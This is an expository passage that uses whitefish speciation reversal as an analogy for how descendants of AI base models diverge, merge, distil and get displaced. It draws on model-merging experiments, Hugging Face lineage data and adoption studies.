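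Like pollution, a new competitor can push two types together. Bhat, Amundsen and colleagues (2014), in *Speciation Reversal in European Whitefish*, studied a subarctic lake where two types of whitefish had lived on different food. Then vendace, a related fish that was better at catching plankton, arrived and forced the plankton-eating whitefish into the other type's habitat. The displaced fish survived and interbred with the other type. The two types were still genetically distinct in 1993, but by 2008, about three generations later, they had become a single population.

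### How exchange undoes divergence

Dieckmann and Doebeli's simulations showed that random mating can prevent a population from splitting. In the whitefish, interbreeding also undid a split that had already happened. Frei and colleagues found that, even before the pollution, no point in the genome completely separated one Lake Constance species from the others. The species differed in how common each variant was, and such differences shrink quickly when populations mix.

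Suppose that in every generation a share m of each population's genes comes from the other population. If nothing opposes the mixing, a difference of d between them becomes

(1 − 2m)d

in the next generation. With m = 5%, half the difference is gone after about seven generations.

Selection normally opposes this mixing. Suppose one variant of a gene is better in deep water and another in shallow water, and that fish with the right variant for their depth leave 20% more offspring. With 5% exchange between the populations, each variant settles at about 77% in its own population and 23% in the other, a difference of 55 percentage points. The difference falls to about 9 points if the two depths become so alike that the advantage drops to 2%, or to about 13 points if the advantage stays at 20% but exchange rises to 20%. Pollution caused both changes at once, because it left the fish with fewer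 distinct ways of living and fewer separate places to spawn. With an advantage of 2% and exchange of 20%, the difference falls from 55 points to 13 in three generations and eventually to less than 2.

The real genomes fit this account fairly well. Hudson and colleagues examined 183 fish from nine lakes, looking for regions that differed so much between species that selection must have been maintaining the difference. They found fewer such regions in the more polluted lakes. The sample included fewer than ten fish from most species, so the trend is more reliable than the count for any one lake.

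### Merging and distillation between sibling models

Merging two AI models could reduce the difference between them in the same way. Suppose a coding model and a legal model descend from the same base, and at each release, each developer sets every weight to 95% of its own model's value plus 5% of the other's. The difference between the weights then shrinks by the factor 1 − 2m per release, as the difference between the fish does, and halves after about seven releases. If both developers use the average of the two models instead, the difference disappears in one release. The models' behaviour may not converge in proportion to their weights, but they become the same model once their weights are identical.

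Further training on each firm's own customers would act as selection and push the models apart again. The balance between the two forces would determine whether the types stayed distinct. Applying this to AI is an extrapolation from fish, and the 5% figure is arbitrary.

Distillation makes models behave more alike without combining their weights. If the legal model's developer trains it on the coding model's answers, it becomes more like the coding model. If the coding model's developer does the same in return, each model moves toward the other. Merging requires both sets of weights, but distillation requires only the other model's answers, which a company that sells access to its model has to give its customers.

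The whitefish also suggest that such exchange would do the most damage once niches had begun to disappear. While the deep water was habitable, selection helped keep the species apart despite some interbreeding. Similarly, developers would have little reason to blend a coding model with a legal one until customers' needs had become alike. Exchange would then speed up the loss of the specialized types.

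The comparison fails in several respects, most of which make model types more likely to survive than fish species. Interbreeding can replace two fish species with hybrids, because every fish that mates with the other species has fewer purebred young. Merging two models leaves both originals intact, so their owners can keep running them beside the merged version, and the types disappear only if users or owners abandon them. Fish that share a spawning ground also can't avoid mixing, whereas models are merged only when somebody who holds both decides to merge them. The owner of an archived model can also run it again, but nobody can bring back the Kilch from the scales kept in paper bags.

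Developers can also choose what to exchange, whereas a young fish inherits a random half of each parent's genes, including those for the wrong depth. A developer could, for example, distil only the other model's skill at following long instructions and leave out its legal knowledge. Such selective exchange might help types to last. General improvements in one lineage probably ended the coexistence in Lenski's population Ara-1. If developers regularly copied such improvements between two AI specialists, neither would fall far behind. But selective exchange would also help a developer build an all-round model like the one that eliminated both specialists in the earlier example of the coding and legal market.

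Over time, though, species become better protected against merging than AI types would. Frei and colleagues explain that species in a young radiation can still interbreed because complete barriers to reproduction take far longer to evolve than new species do. Once those barriers exist, pollution in a lake can still kill off a species but can no longer cause it to merge with another. Averaging the weights of two models may likewise stop working once the models have diverged far enough. Distillation has no such limit, because a model can learn from another's answers however different their weights are. Sibling models separated for many generations could therefore still converge whenever their developers found it profitable.

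## Language models bred from one base

Selection kept the whitefish species apart while interbreeding pulled them together. Researchers who breed language models by merging them can control the strength of both forces. They aim to build more capable systems, not to test whether types can coexist, so their experiments give only indirect evidence about coexistence. The relevant questions are whether variety arose from selection alone or because the designers rewarded it, and whether a type that had become rare could have recovered.

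### Sharing out the credit

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a breeding program called M2N2. It keeps an archive of a fixed number of models. At each step it merges two of them by cutting their lists of weights at a random point and blending the parts on either side of the cut in different proportions. The new model enters the archive if it outperforms the worst one there.

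An ordinary breeding program would score a model by adding up the problems it solves. M2N2 gives each problem a limited supply of credit, and the models that solve it have to share that credit. A model's fitness is

f = Σⱼ cⱼsⱼ/zⱼ

where sⱼ is the model's score on problem j, zⱼ is the sum of all the archived models' scores on that problem, and cⱼ is the credit available. If answers are simply right or wrong, cⱼ is 1. A problem that all twenty models in an archive solve is then worth a twentieth of a point to each of them, while a problem that only one model solves is worth a whole point.

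Suppose type A solves 70 problems out of 100, type B solves 40, and 20 of those problems are solved by both. Under ordinary scoring, A beats B by 70 to 40. Under M2N2's rule, a single B among nineteen As scores 21 points, because it gets full credit for the 20 problems that only it can solve, while each A scores about 3.6. A single A among nineteen Bs scores 51 points, while each B scores about 2.1. Each type can therefore invade a population of the other, and they balance at about fourteen As and six Bs.

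A and B would both lose to an all-rounder, like the coding and legal specialists in the earlier example. A model that solves all 90 of the problems that A and B solve between them would earn about 7.1 points on joining that mixture, compared with 4.3 for each A and 3.8 for each B.

M2N2 is designed to produce all-rounders of this kind. It picks the first parent by fitness and the second for its success on problems that the first gets wrong, a preference that Abrantes and colleagues call attraction. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, a summary by the three researchers' employer, Sakana AI, describes the specialists that competition creates as "perfect for merging". In Dieckmann and Doebeli's simulations, a sexual population split once individuals came to prefer partners like themselves. M2N2 works against such a split because it pairs models with different strengths.

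Abrantes and colleagues first bred small networks to recognize handwritten digits, starting from random weights. They measured variety by how evenly the archive divided between models that labelled an image correctly and models that didn't. With M2N2, variety rose sharply, then declined slowly as weak models dropped out. In a plain genetic algorithm, which doesn't limit credit, variety fell sharply early on, and merging made the fall steeper. The more the researchers weakened M2N2's competition, the sooner the population settled on an inferior solution.

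Another method reserved places in the archive for particular kinds of model. Variety kept increasing, but much of it came from poor models that kept their places only because no other model of their kind had appeared. An owner who subsidized an unpopular AI specialist would preserve variety in the same way.

The second experiment used two descendants of Meta's Llama 2, one specialized in maths and the other in tasks such as shopping on websites. The maths specialist scored 74 out of 100 on a maths test and 0 on a shopping test, and the other model scored 6 and 89. The merged model that M2N2 bred from them scored 40 and 87. The genetic algorithm produced a model that scored 32 and 88, and the algorithm's whole archive converged on almost a single solution.

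M2N2's merged model was a better all-rounder than either parent, but it had lost nearly half of the maths specialist's ability. At least 34 of every 100 maths problems must have been ones that the specialist could solve and the merged model could not. If a single maths specialist joined an archive of fourteen merged copies, and the test contained 100 problems of each kind, the specialist would earn at least 34 points under M2N2's rule and each merged copy at most about nine, so the specialist could invade easily. Under ordinary scoring it would lose, averaging 37 to the merged model's 63. This is only a calculation from the published scores, since the researchers didn't try to reintroduce a specialist.

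So the specialist's survival depends on a rule that the designers chose, but the rule is fairly realistic. In a market, once one model has done a job, that job is no longer available to others, whereas ordinary scoring lets any number of models earn full credit for the same problem. M2N2 is less realistic in giving every problem the same credit, so a model can do well with a rare skill that nobody would pay for.

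Abrantes and colleagues also suspect that breeding models by merging limits how far they diverge. Merging tends to fail when two models have diverged widely, so a model that could no longer merge with the others would stop improving and eventually lose its place in the population. They suggest that breeders could measure compatibility and use it to develop separate "species" that merge only among themselves. They haven't tested either idea.

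### Breeding the tasks as well

M2N2 uses the same problems throughout a run. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, another Sakana AI system, which keeps producing new tasks as the models evolve. It starts with three fine-tuned descendants of one base model, typically a general assistant, a coding specialist and a maths specialist, so human developers have already made the first split.

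In each of 50 generations, AC/DC makes eight new models. To make each one, it calculates how the weights of two parents differ from the base model's, then adds a weighted mixture of these differences to the base. It also makes small random changes to some of the new models. It tests them all on up to 250 tasks, discards any that produce gibberish, and keeps at most sixteen models for further breeding.

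Every five generations, a much larger language model writes new tasks, each with an answer and a program to score it. It writes harder versions of tasks that most of the population can solve, easier versions of tasks that most models fail, and some tasks of a new kind. Further checks remove tasks that closely resemble old ones or that no model can solve.

The model that solves the most tasks always keeps its place in the archive. AC/DC ranks the others mainly by what they can do that better models can't. If the best model solves 180 tasks, a near-copy that solves 178 of the same tasks adds nothing, so it ranks low. A model that solves only 120 ranks above the near-copy if 30 of those are tasks that neither stronger model can solve.

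At the end, AC/DC picks a team of three or eight models that together solve as many of its own tasks as possible. Dai and colleagues then measure the team's coverage on eight standard tests. Coverage is the percentage of questions that at least one member answers correctly. If two models each solve half of a test, their coverage is 50% when they solve the same half and 100% when they solve opposite halves.

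They tried this with four model families. On average, the eight-model teams covered 10.2 percentage points more than a much larger model from the same family, and 3.0 points more than OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a team of eight 7-billion-parameter models covered 75.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for a single 72-billion-parameter model.

But the team had eight attempts at each question and the large model had one, so Dai and colleagues also gave the original models eight attempts, with some randomness so that their answers would differ.

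| Coverage (%) | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models bred by AC/DC, one attempt each | 70.2 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 60.4 |
| General assistant, eight attempts | 71.2 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 53.3 |
| Three original models, eight attempts in all | 72.9 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| Large model, one attempt | 61.3 | 65.3 | 69.3 | 47.7 |

In three of the four families, the three original models did slightly better than the eight bred from them. In a fifth family, Llama 3, the bred team covered 61.4%, while the general assistant covered 65.5% in eight attempts. Dai and colleagues attribute this to seed models that merge badly. Coverage also assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among the eight. When another model chose one answer, the bred team beat the large model in only two of the four families.

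Dai and colleagues object that the eight attempts were divided arbitrarily among the three original models, and that repeating attempts doesn't yield new models. That is a fair defence of AC/DC as a way of developing models. But if three unchanged models can cover as many questions through repeated attempts as 50 generations of breeding can, high coverage is poor evidence that a population has split into more types.

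The models' results by subject are better evidence. In one team of eight, one model correctly answered chemistry questions that none of the others could. Another was strongest in biology, and a third did well in business and computer science. The general assistant's results in each subject hardly varied across repeated attempts.

Dai and colleagues also tested what happened when AC/DC selected models by overall score alone. On seven of the tests, coverage fell from 69.0% to 67.8% for a team of eight and from 60.8% to 58.4% for a team of three. Most of the variety seems to have survived without a reward, although the system still generated varied tasks and still chose a final team whose members complemented one another. AC/DC also saves its population every five generations and can choose the team from everything it has saved. Some of the eight may have dropped out of the population long before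 others appeared, so the team's coverage doesn't show that its members ever coexisted.

New models kept entering the archive when the tasks changed, while fewer and fewer entered on a fixed set of problems. In the Qwen2.5 family, changing the tasks also raised the coverage of an eight-model team from 64.3% to 67.9%. But once all sixteen places in the archive are full, each new model displaces another, so a steady supply of new niches can produce constant turnover without making any type of model last.

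AC/DC can't show whether a type would recover after becoming rare, because it has no measure of how common a model is. A model that solves twice as many tasks as another still occupies one place, whereas a successful strain in Lenski's flasks grew in number.

### Copies that train on their own answers

M2N2's language models and AC/DC's both descended from specialists that people had trained. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, began with identical copies of one model. Three copies, the proposers, each answered the same 500 maths questions. Three more, the critics, each read a summary of the other answers and wrote a revised one. They counted the majority's final answer as correct, even if it was wrong.

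The researchers trained each proposer on its own answers that matched the majority's. They trained each critic on its own exchanges that ended in the majority answer, including some in which the first answer was wrong. They repeated the process for five rounds, so each copy built up a different training history.

Accuracy on competition maths problems rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth with copies of Microsoft's Phi-3, and from 22.5% to 28.2% with copies of the French model Mistral. When the researchers repeatedly trained a single model on answers from such debates, its accuracy stopped improving after the first round and then fell.

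Variety followed a similar pattern. It increased over the rounds when measured by how improbable each copy's answers were according to another copy, and stayed roughly constant by other measures, including how often the copies' final answers disagreed. Variety fell sharply when the researchers trained a single model and sampled several answers from it.

The six copies remained different because the researchers kept their training data separate and gave them two different roles. Nobody rewarded the copies for being different, and the variety didn't come from selection, since no copy could multiply or disappear.

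Subramaniam and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain how identical copies might specialize. Each copy divides a fixed amount of skill, equal to 1, among three topics. Each round of training multiplies the copy's skill S in each topic by 1 + S, then rescales the three skills so that they add up to 1. A copy that starts by chance with skills of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 has about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 after five rounds, and 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03 after fifteen.

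The researchers conclude that this ensures diversity among the copies, but their equations don't guarantee it. The equations make each copy specialize regardless of what the others do. If three copies each settle on one of three topics at random, the chance that they all choose different topics is only 22%, and the chance that they all choose the same one is 11%. A copy gains nothing by taking up a neglected topic, so being rare is no advantage. The trade-off between topics is also an assumption, since the rescaling forces every gain in one topic to reduce another.

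In the actual experiment, training on majority answers could even put a rare ability at a disadvantage. If only one copy solves a problem and it fails to persuade the others, the majority settles on a wrong answer, and that copy doesn't train on its own correct answer.

### Selection without a bonus for variety

*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that merges and mutates language models, choosing each parent with a probability proportional to its fitness. If one type scores 60% and another scores 50%, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a fifth each generation, however rare the second becomes. If the two types don't interbreed, the better one grows from half the population to 99% in about 25 generations. Hardin's two bank accounts behave the same way, though their interest rates differ by much less.

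Selection can produce variety without an explicit bonus for it if there are several separate rewards to compete for. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), identical learners compete in niches where the winner takes the reward. The learners specialize even without a bonus for doing so, though a bonus speeds up the process. Two specialists in the same niche each win half of its rewards on average. One of them gains by moving to an empty niche, where it would win every reward, unless the crowded niche is worth more than twice as much.

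Rarity is therefore still an advantage without the bonus, because the reward in each niche is limited, as in M2N2. This makes spontaneous specialization more plausible for AI models, which also compete for a limited amount of work. But the niches in this case exist from the start, whereas an AI lineage may have to create some of its own, as Lenski's bacteria did by releasing acetate.

Variety can also help a group without protecting any of its members. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studies groups of language models over ten rounds of training, during which the models tend to deteriorate. Groups with an intermediate level of diversity deteriorated least. However, the experimenters chose how many different models each group contained. A company choosing a model for its own work would have little reason to pay for a weaker one just to keep the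 wider population from deteriorating.

These experiments make it plausible that descendants of one base model could divide a range of work among themselves, and M2N2 provides a mechanism that could keep them apart. None of the experiments tested whether these types would coexist once the designers stopped managing the population. Chow tested coexistence among digital organisms by making each type rare in turn and seeing whether it recovered. Researchers could do the same with models competing for a limited supply of paid work.

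They would also have to keep adding new models, and merging alone would be too weak a test. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AC/DC mostly recombines abilities that its seed models already have, so it can't produce a general model trained afresh with more data and computing power, which is the kind of new model that most threatens specialists.

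## Family trees of open models, and specialists against the next general model

In the breeding experiments, researchers chose the parents and the rules of selection. On Hugging Face, thousands of developers make those choices separately, and their models compete with new general models that companies train from scratch. The platform's public records are the nearest thing we have to a field study of one base model's descendants. They show which models developers build on and, less reliably, which ones people keep using.

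### Wide trees with few generations

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees by linking models to the parents named in their metadata, the descriptive data attached to each model. The metadata can also record whether the developer fine-tuned the parent, added an adapter, quantized it or merged it with another model. The method misses any descent that a developer didn't record. It also treats different sizes of one model as unrelated, so the versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters each start a separate tree.

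The trees are mostly wide and shallow. Among fine-tunes, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child links and nearly 120 million sibling pairs, but only 40,922 lines of three generations and 10,965 of four. Each fine-tune in this count has a single parent, so the figures imply that 79% of fine-tunes come straight from a model with no fine-tuning parent on record, which will usually be a base model. The other 21% come from a model that was itself a fine-tune. For 6% of all fine-tunes, the grandparent was a fine-tune too.

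Most fine-tunes on Hugging Face therefore belong to lines too short to pass changes down through several generations, although some models sit nearly forty generations below their founder. A long line isn't necessarily a new type, because a developer who uploads each stage of one training run as the child of the previous stage would also create a long line.

The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, gaining few members at first, then many, then few again. The curves show running totals of uploads, which can't fall, so a curve levels off when developers have largely stopped building on that family. People may still be using its existing models.

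### Siblings that change in the same direction

Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each of two children changes two of them at random. Each child still shares eight traits with the parent, but the children share only about 6.4 with each other on average, because their changes rarely coincide. If both children make the same two changes, they share all ten. In this example, siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if they share more than half of their changes.

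Laufer and colleagues also found that if models often switch from trait A to trait B, few switch back. About 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, usually including English.

The descendants' general drift towards English looks more like a population moving together than one splitting apart, because a split would require some of them to move in the opposite direction.

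The average similarity of siblings can't rule out a split, however. Suppose each model has ten traits, and half of a parent's children change two of them in one way while the other half change the same two in another way. Siblings in the same half share all ten traits, and siblings in different halves share eight. The average is about nine, still more than the eight that each child shares with the parent. A family that had split cleanly into two types could therefore produce the result Laufer and colleagues found. To detect a split, they would need to check whether siblings fall into separate clusters.

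One result hints at new niches. About 23% of children have a different listed task from their parent, such as classifying text instead of generating it. Most of these changes also follow one ordering, but members of a family could stop at different points along it. Some could stay at text generation while others moved on to classification, and the two groups would then do different work.

Metadata also depends partly on the tools that developers use. About 30% of derivative models have documentation labeled as automatically generated, and a child model's documentation is on average half as long as its parent's. Two developers who use the same fine-tuning software may therefore publish nearly identical descriptions, even if one model is for contracts and the other is for computer code. A developer can also rewrite a model's description without changing how the model behaves.

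manlius, who writes a newsletter on complex systems, makes a similar point about the Model Atlas, another map of Hugging Face, by Horwitz and colleagues. Models with a common ancestor can come to behave differently, and unrelated models can acquire similar abilities. The weights themselves can help to fill gaps in the recorded ancestry, because parent and child usually have similar weights. But weights that reveal who descends from whom still don't show who competes with whom. For that, researchers would have to give siblings the same jobs and compare the results.

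### How long descendants last

Most models on Hugging Face attract little lasting attention. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected the discussions attached to 1.1 million models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any discussion or proposed change. For most of these, activity soon stopped. Some groups of users moved on to other models, and a few stayed with one for a long time. Drawing on this work, Hugging Face (2026) reports in its spring review that engagement lasts about six weeks on average.

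A model that people discuss for six weeks may stay in use for longer. A company can run a model for years without posting about it, and people have the most questions when a model is new. Models also seldom receive updates after release, unlike software projects, so their users have little new to discuss.

Download counts have the opposite fault of making old models look more widely used than they are. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the platform's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They found that models from before 2023 still accounted for a disproportionate share of downloads, largely because automated systems kept fetching them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test new code.

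To remove such traffic, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. That is sensible for measuring current popularity, but the filtered counts can't be used to judge whether a type lasts, because they exclude every model once it is a year old. The raw counts include older models but overstate their use.

Turnover among the most popular models is fast. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the platform's top 1,000 models changed from one snapshot to the next. The leading packages on NPM, a library of reusable code for JavaScript programmers, were much more stable. The paper also found only a weak link between a model's downloads and its number of direct descendants. The fitted line implies that a model with ten times the downloads has about 1.4 times as many direct descendants. Popularity with users is therefore largely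 separate from success as an ancestor, whereas a bacterial strain that grows well automatically leaves more descendants.

Scientific papers provide a better record of use, because researchers have to name the models behind their results. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. A classifier separated papers that used a model as a research tool from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose after release, peaked and then declined. A family tree whose total size follows an S-curve shows the same pattern in the number of models added each year.

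Use of newer models rises and falls more quickly. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about eighteen months. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and finds that lifespans shrink by 23% with each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another lasts less than half as long.

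Some shortening is inevitable in such data, since a 2023 model that will peak in 2028 can't yet appear long-lived. Trišović excluded models that were still rising and repeated the analysis with stricter minimum ages. The decline shrank only slightly, so future peaks probably don't explain most of it.

Specialized models show no sign of having lasted longer than general ones, though we would expect some if they had occupied well-protected niches. Once Trišović accounted for the year of release, a model's size, design, openness and type of training explained little of the variation in lifespan. Fine-tuned models attracted fewer users than base models, although the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Among 26 models released before 2022, the ten that best kept their users were all base models. Only 18 of the models in the lifespan analysis were fine-tuned, so these results are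 too weak to show that specialists have shorter lifespans.

### When a better base appears

Whole families of models can be displaced, as well as single models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and recorded which ones developers built new derivatives from. It excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model for use on personal computers.

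In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives came from models by the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama family then became the largest source, reaching 44% in August 2024. By February 2026, Llama's share had fallen to 11%, while the share of Alibaba's Qwen family had risen from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Over those 25 months, the ratio of new Qwen derivatives to all others doubled about every three months on average.

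Qwen therefore passed the first half of the invasion test by growing quickly from a small share. But the older families, Llama and Google's Gemma, each kept about 10% of new derivatives from May 2025 onwards, despite few new releases. Competitive exclusion predicts that their shares would keep falling towards zero, so a steady 10% for nearly a year suggests that something protects them, or at least that exclusion is slow.

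Use on rented computers changed more abruptly. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, measures use by the amount of text processed. Llama's share of the open-model total there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to a recorded zero by August. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some customers may still have used Llama after it fell out of the top ten. Newcomers can rise just as fast. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and it had 27.2% of the total by January 2026.

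These figures count new derivatives, not those still in use. Llama's falling share shows that developers preferred other bases for new work, but thousands of older Llama derivatives may still be running. The number of new Llama derivatives could also have held steady as Llama's share fell, if the total was growing.

Even Qwen, the winning family, is less of a lineage than its name suggests. Its rise spans several generations of base models, including Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Choksi and colleagues note that models with the same brand name can differ considerably in design and training data. If Alibaba trained each generation from scratch, the new base inherited the brand and much of the company's know-how, but not the weights. Models derived from the old base would then have no descendants in the new generation, even though Alibaba made both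 bases.

Qwen's dominance also depends on which models we count. Longpre and colleagues count image generators and many other kinds of model, and attribute downloads to whoever uploaded the file. By their measure, Qwen had under 5% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. They describe a cycle in which new technology first spreads influence among many developers, then concentrates it again around the leaders of the next wave.

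Similar replacements occur among the designs that models are built on. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) catalogued 125 named designs from 2012 to 2024. The last new variant of the recurrent network, once the standard design for processing text, appeared in 2015. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began to diversify in 2017. Spiro compares this to a mass extinction followed by a radiation. The comparison rests on very few transitions, and a design can stay in use long after researchers stop inventing variants of it. But it fits the pattern in the family trees, where most new variety comes from the latest successful ancestor rather than from the specialized descendants of earlier ones.

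### Does specializing cost a model its other abilities?

Fine-tuning might create the trade-off that branching needs, because training on new examples can overwrite what a network learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The lists of languages on Hugging Face could be shrinking even if the models haven't forgotten any languages. A developer who fine-tunes a model on English contracts has no reason to check whether it still writes good Portuguese, and may leave Portuguese off the list. To measure forgetting, researchers would have to test the model in Portuguese before and after fine-tuning.

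The two Llama 2 specialists in the M2N2 experiments come closer to a direct measurement. The maths specialist failed the shopping test completely, but without their common ancestor's scores we can't tell whether it lost that ability or never had it. When the two specialists were merged, the resulting model lost nearly half of the maths ability. That is a large trade-off, but it applies to only one way of combining two models of the same size. A single model trained on both kinds of work might have lost much less.

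Forgetting alone doesn't establish the trade-off that branching needs. Developers can help a model keep its earlier abilities by mixing some of the old examples into the new training. An adapter avoids the problem altogether, since the operator can unload it for other work. Specialists are safe from replacement by a general model only if every affordable way to gain one ability reduces another.

Researchers could test this directly by training many models of the same size on different mixtures of two kinds of work, then plotting the best scores on one kind against the best scores on the other. If the curve bends inward, two specialists can beat any generalist of that size. The researchers would then repeat the test with a larger model. If it beat both specialists at their own work, the trade-off would give them an advantage only over models of their own size.

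Forgetting may not matter to customers. A law firm that uses one model for contracts can use another for programming, so it loses nothing if the contract model has forgotten how to write code. The specialist survives as long as it is the best choice for contracts, in quality or price, so the important comparison is with the newest general model on that task.

The adoption studies don't make that comparison. Hugging Face states that fine-tuning often narrows the gap between small models and the leading ones, but it gives no test results, and the small models would still be behind. Trišović cites one relevant case, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues of models fine-tuned to grade other models' answers. These graders performed poorly on answers from models newer than those they had trained on. The graders hadn't changed, but the answers they had to grade had, so a specialist can lose its niche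 even before a better general model competes for it.

### How long a specialist's lead lasts

Even without measured leads, we can work out how large a lead would have to be. Suppose a general model scores 100 at both contract review and coding, and fine-tuning raises its contract review score to 105 but lowers its coding score to 97. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one capability index, estimated in September 2026 that the best score on this index was rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose general models improve at this rate on both tasks.

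The best general model then catches up with the specialist on contracts after 5/14 of a year, or about four months. By then it leads the specialist by eight points on coding, so the specialist is no longer better at any task.

The calculation so far assumes that the specialist's parent was the best general model on the day the specialist appeared. In practice, a developer needs time to collect examples, train and test, and an open base model may already be behind the leading closed ones. If the lead over the parent is L points, general models gain g points a year, and the parent is d months behind the best model when the specialist appears, the lead lasts

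T = 12L/g − d

months. With g = 14:

| Assumed lead over the parent (points) | Parent is the best general model | Parent is three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 months | no lead |
| 5 | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 10 | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 20 | 17.1 months | 14.1 months |

A three-month delay erases most of a five-point lead but less than a fifth of a twenty-point lead. A specialist would need a lead of at least 42 points to stay ahead for three years without further changes. Epoch's index measures general ability, so progress on a particular task could be much faster or slower. If general models gained only three points a year on contracts, a five-point lead would last twenty months.

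General models also improve in jumps, when companies release new versions. If a new version comes out every six months and scores seven points higher than the last, the specialist keeps its whole five-point lead until the next release, then falls two points behind. The developer's best response is to fine-tune the new version on the same contracts. If this again adds five points, the new specialist scores 112 and the general model 107.

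After three years, the developer has made six contract specialists. There was always demand for one, and the developer always supplied it. It reused its collection of examples and its list of customers, but built each specialist from the weights of a different general model. So although the niche persisted, none of the six descends from another.

DeepSeek similarly moved reasoning ability between families by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on answers from its large reasoning model, R1. According to Lambert and Brand, the most popular Qwen version in its size class had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. Neither family tree alone describes where that model came from, because its weights descend from Qwen but much of its reasoning comes from DeepSeek.

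Re-deriving a specialist from each new base model works only while fine-tuning still improves on the base. If the gain started at five points and shrank by one with each new base, the sixth specialist would be no better than its parent. The niche and the lineage would then disappear, because the general model would do the specialist's work equally well.

Researchers could test this account by picking a speciality, such as contract review, and recording the age of the base model behind each new specialist. If specialists are re-derived from each general model, the bases should always be recent, and each developer's new specialist should descend from a new base rather than from its previous specialist. If specialists form lasting lineages, the distance back to the base should grow by about one generation with each new version.

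The existing data somewhat favour re-derivation. Nearly four-fifths of fine-tunes come straight from a model with no fine-tuned parent on record, and developers moved in large numbers from Mistral to Llama to Qwen. But Laufer and colleagues took a single snapshot of the platform, and Lambert and Brand didn't follow individual specialities. The move to Qwen could have come from new developers with new purposes, while the old ones stayed with Llama or gave up.

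### Niches that a better general model leaves open

A better general model doesn't win every customer, because some can't afford it and others can't use it, and both cost and hardware seem to matter a great deal. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users moved to very large models, while the typical download stayed small enough for an ordinary computer.

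Raw download counts overstate the preference for small models, because automated tests download them constantly and developers release far more of them. Hugging Face cites a comparison by Lambert and Brand's ATOM Project that covers only the leading models in each size range. In it, models with one to nine billion parameters had about four times the downloads of those above 100 billion.

Model families can also separate by size. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, and Qwen has 44% among those below ten billion. Each leads where the other is weaker, as we would expect of two coexisting types. But the two families don't descend from a common base, so they show that size can divide a market without showing that a single lineage will split by size.

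Compression lets people run some large models on cheaper machines that couldn't run the originals, which makes cheap hardware a real niche. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often in compressed form, accounted for over 22% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. But when a better base model is released, the same groups can compress that one instead, and users no longer have a reason to run the old compressed copies.

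Low cost thus protects small models only from large ones, so a new small generalist can still displace an old small specialist. In the contract example, suppose the specialist runs on a laptop and the leading general model needs a data centre. Some firms will keep using the specialist long after the general model has overtaken it, but they will have less reason to once a general model that runs on the same laptop scores 106.

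Privacy has a similar effect. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patients' records to an outside company has to run a model on its own machines. This rules out any model available only over the internet, however capable, but the hospital can still download the next open model and fine-tune it on the same records. Hugging Face says governments can also fine-tune open models on local data under their own laws.

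Private data gives a specialist a more durable lead, because a general model can't learn from records that its developer never sees. If the hospital's records add twenty points and no public source can replace them, general models may take well over a year to catch up, or may never catch up on questions about that hospital's own patients. But the hospital gains most by adding its records to the newest base it can get. Private data therefore preserves the niche and the hospital's place in it, but the hospital still has a reason to abandon the old weights.

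For the lineage itself to last, changing the base model has to be hard. A scientist who needs to reproduce an earlier result has to use the same model, and Trišović notes that open weights make this possible indefinitely. A firm that has spent a year checking one model for a regulated use may not want to repeat the work for a small gain in performance.

A large stock of adapters can also tie users to an old base model, because an adapter usually works only with the model it was trained on. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, volunteers built libraries of adapters for artistic styles. Two uploads of version 1.5, one labelled as an archive, still accounted for 3.5% of downloads among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues don't establish why people wanted such an old model, but the adapters are a plausible reason, since users who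 switched to a newer generator would have had to replace their collections.

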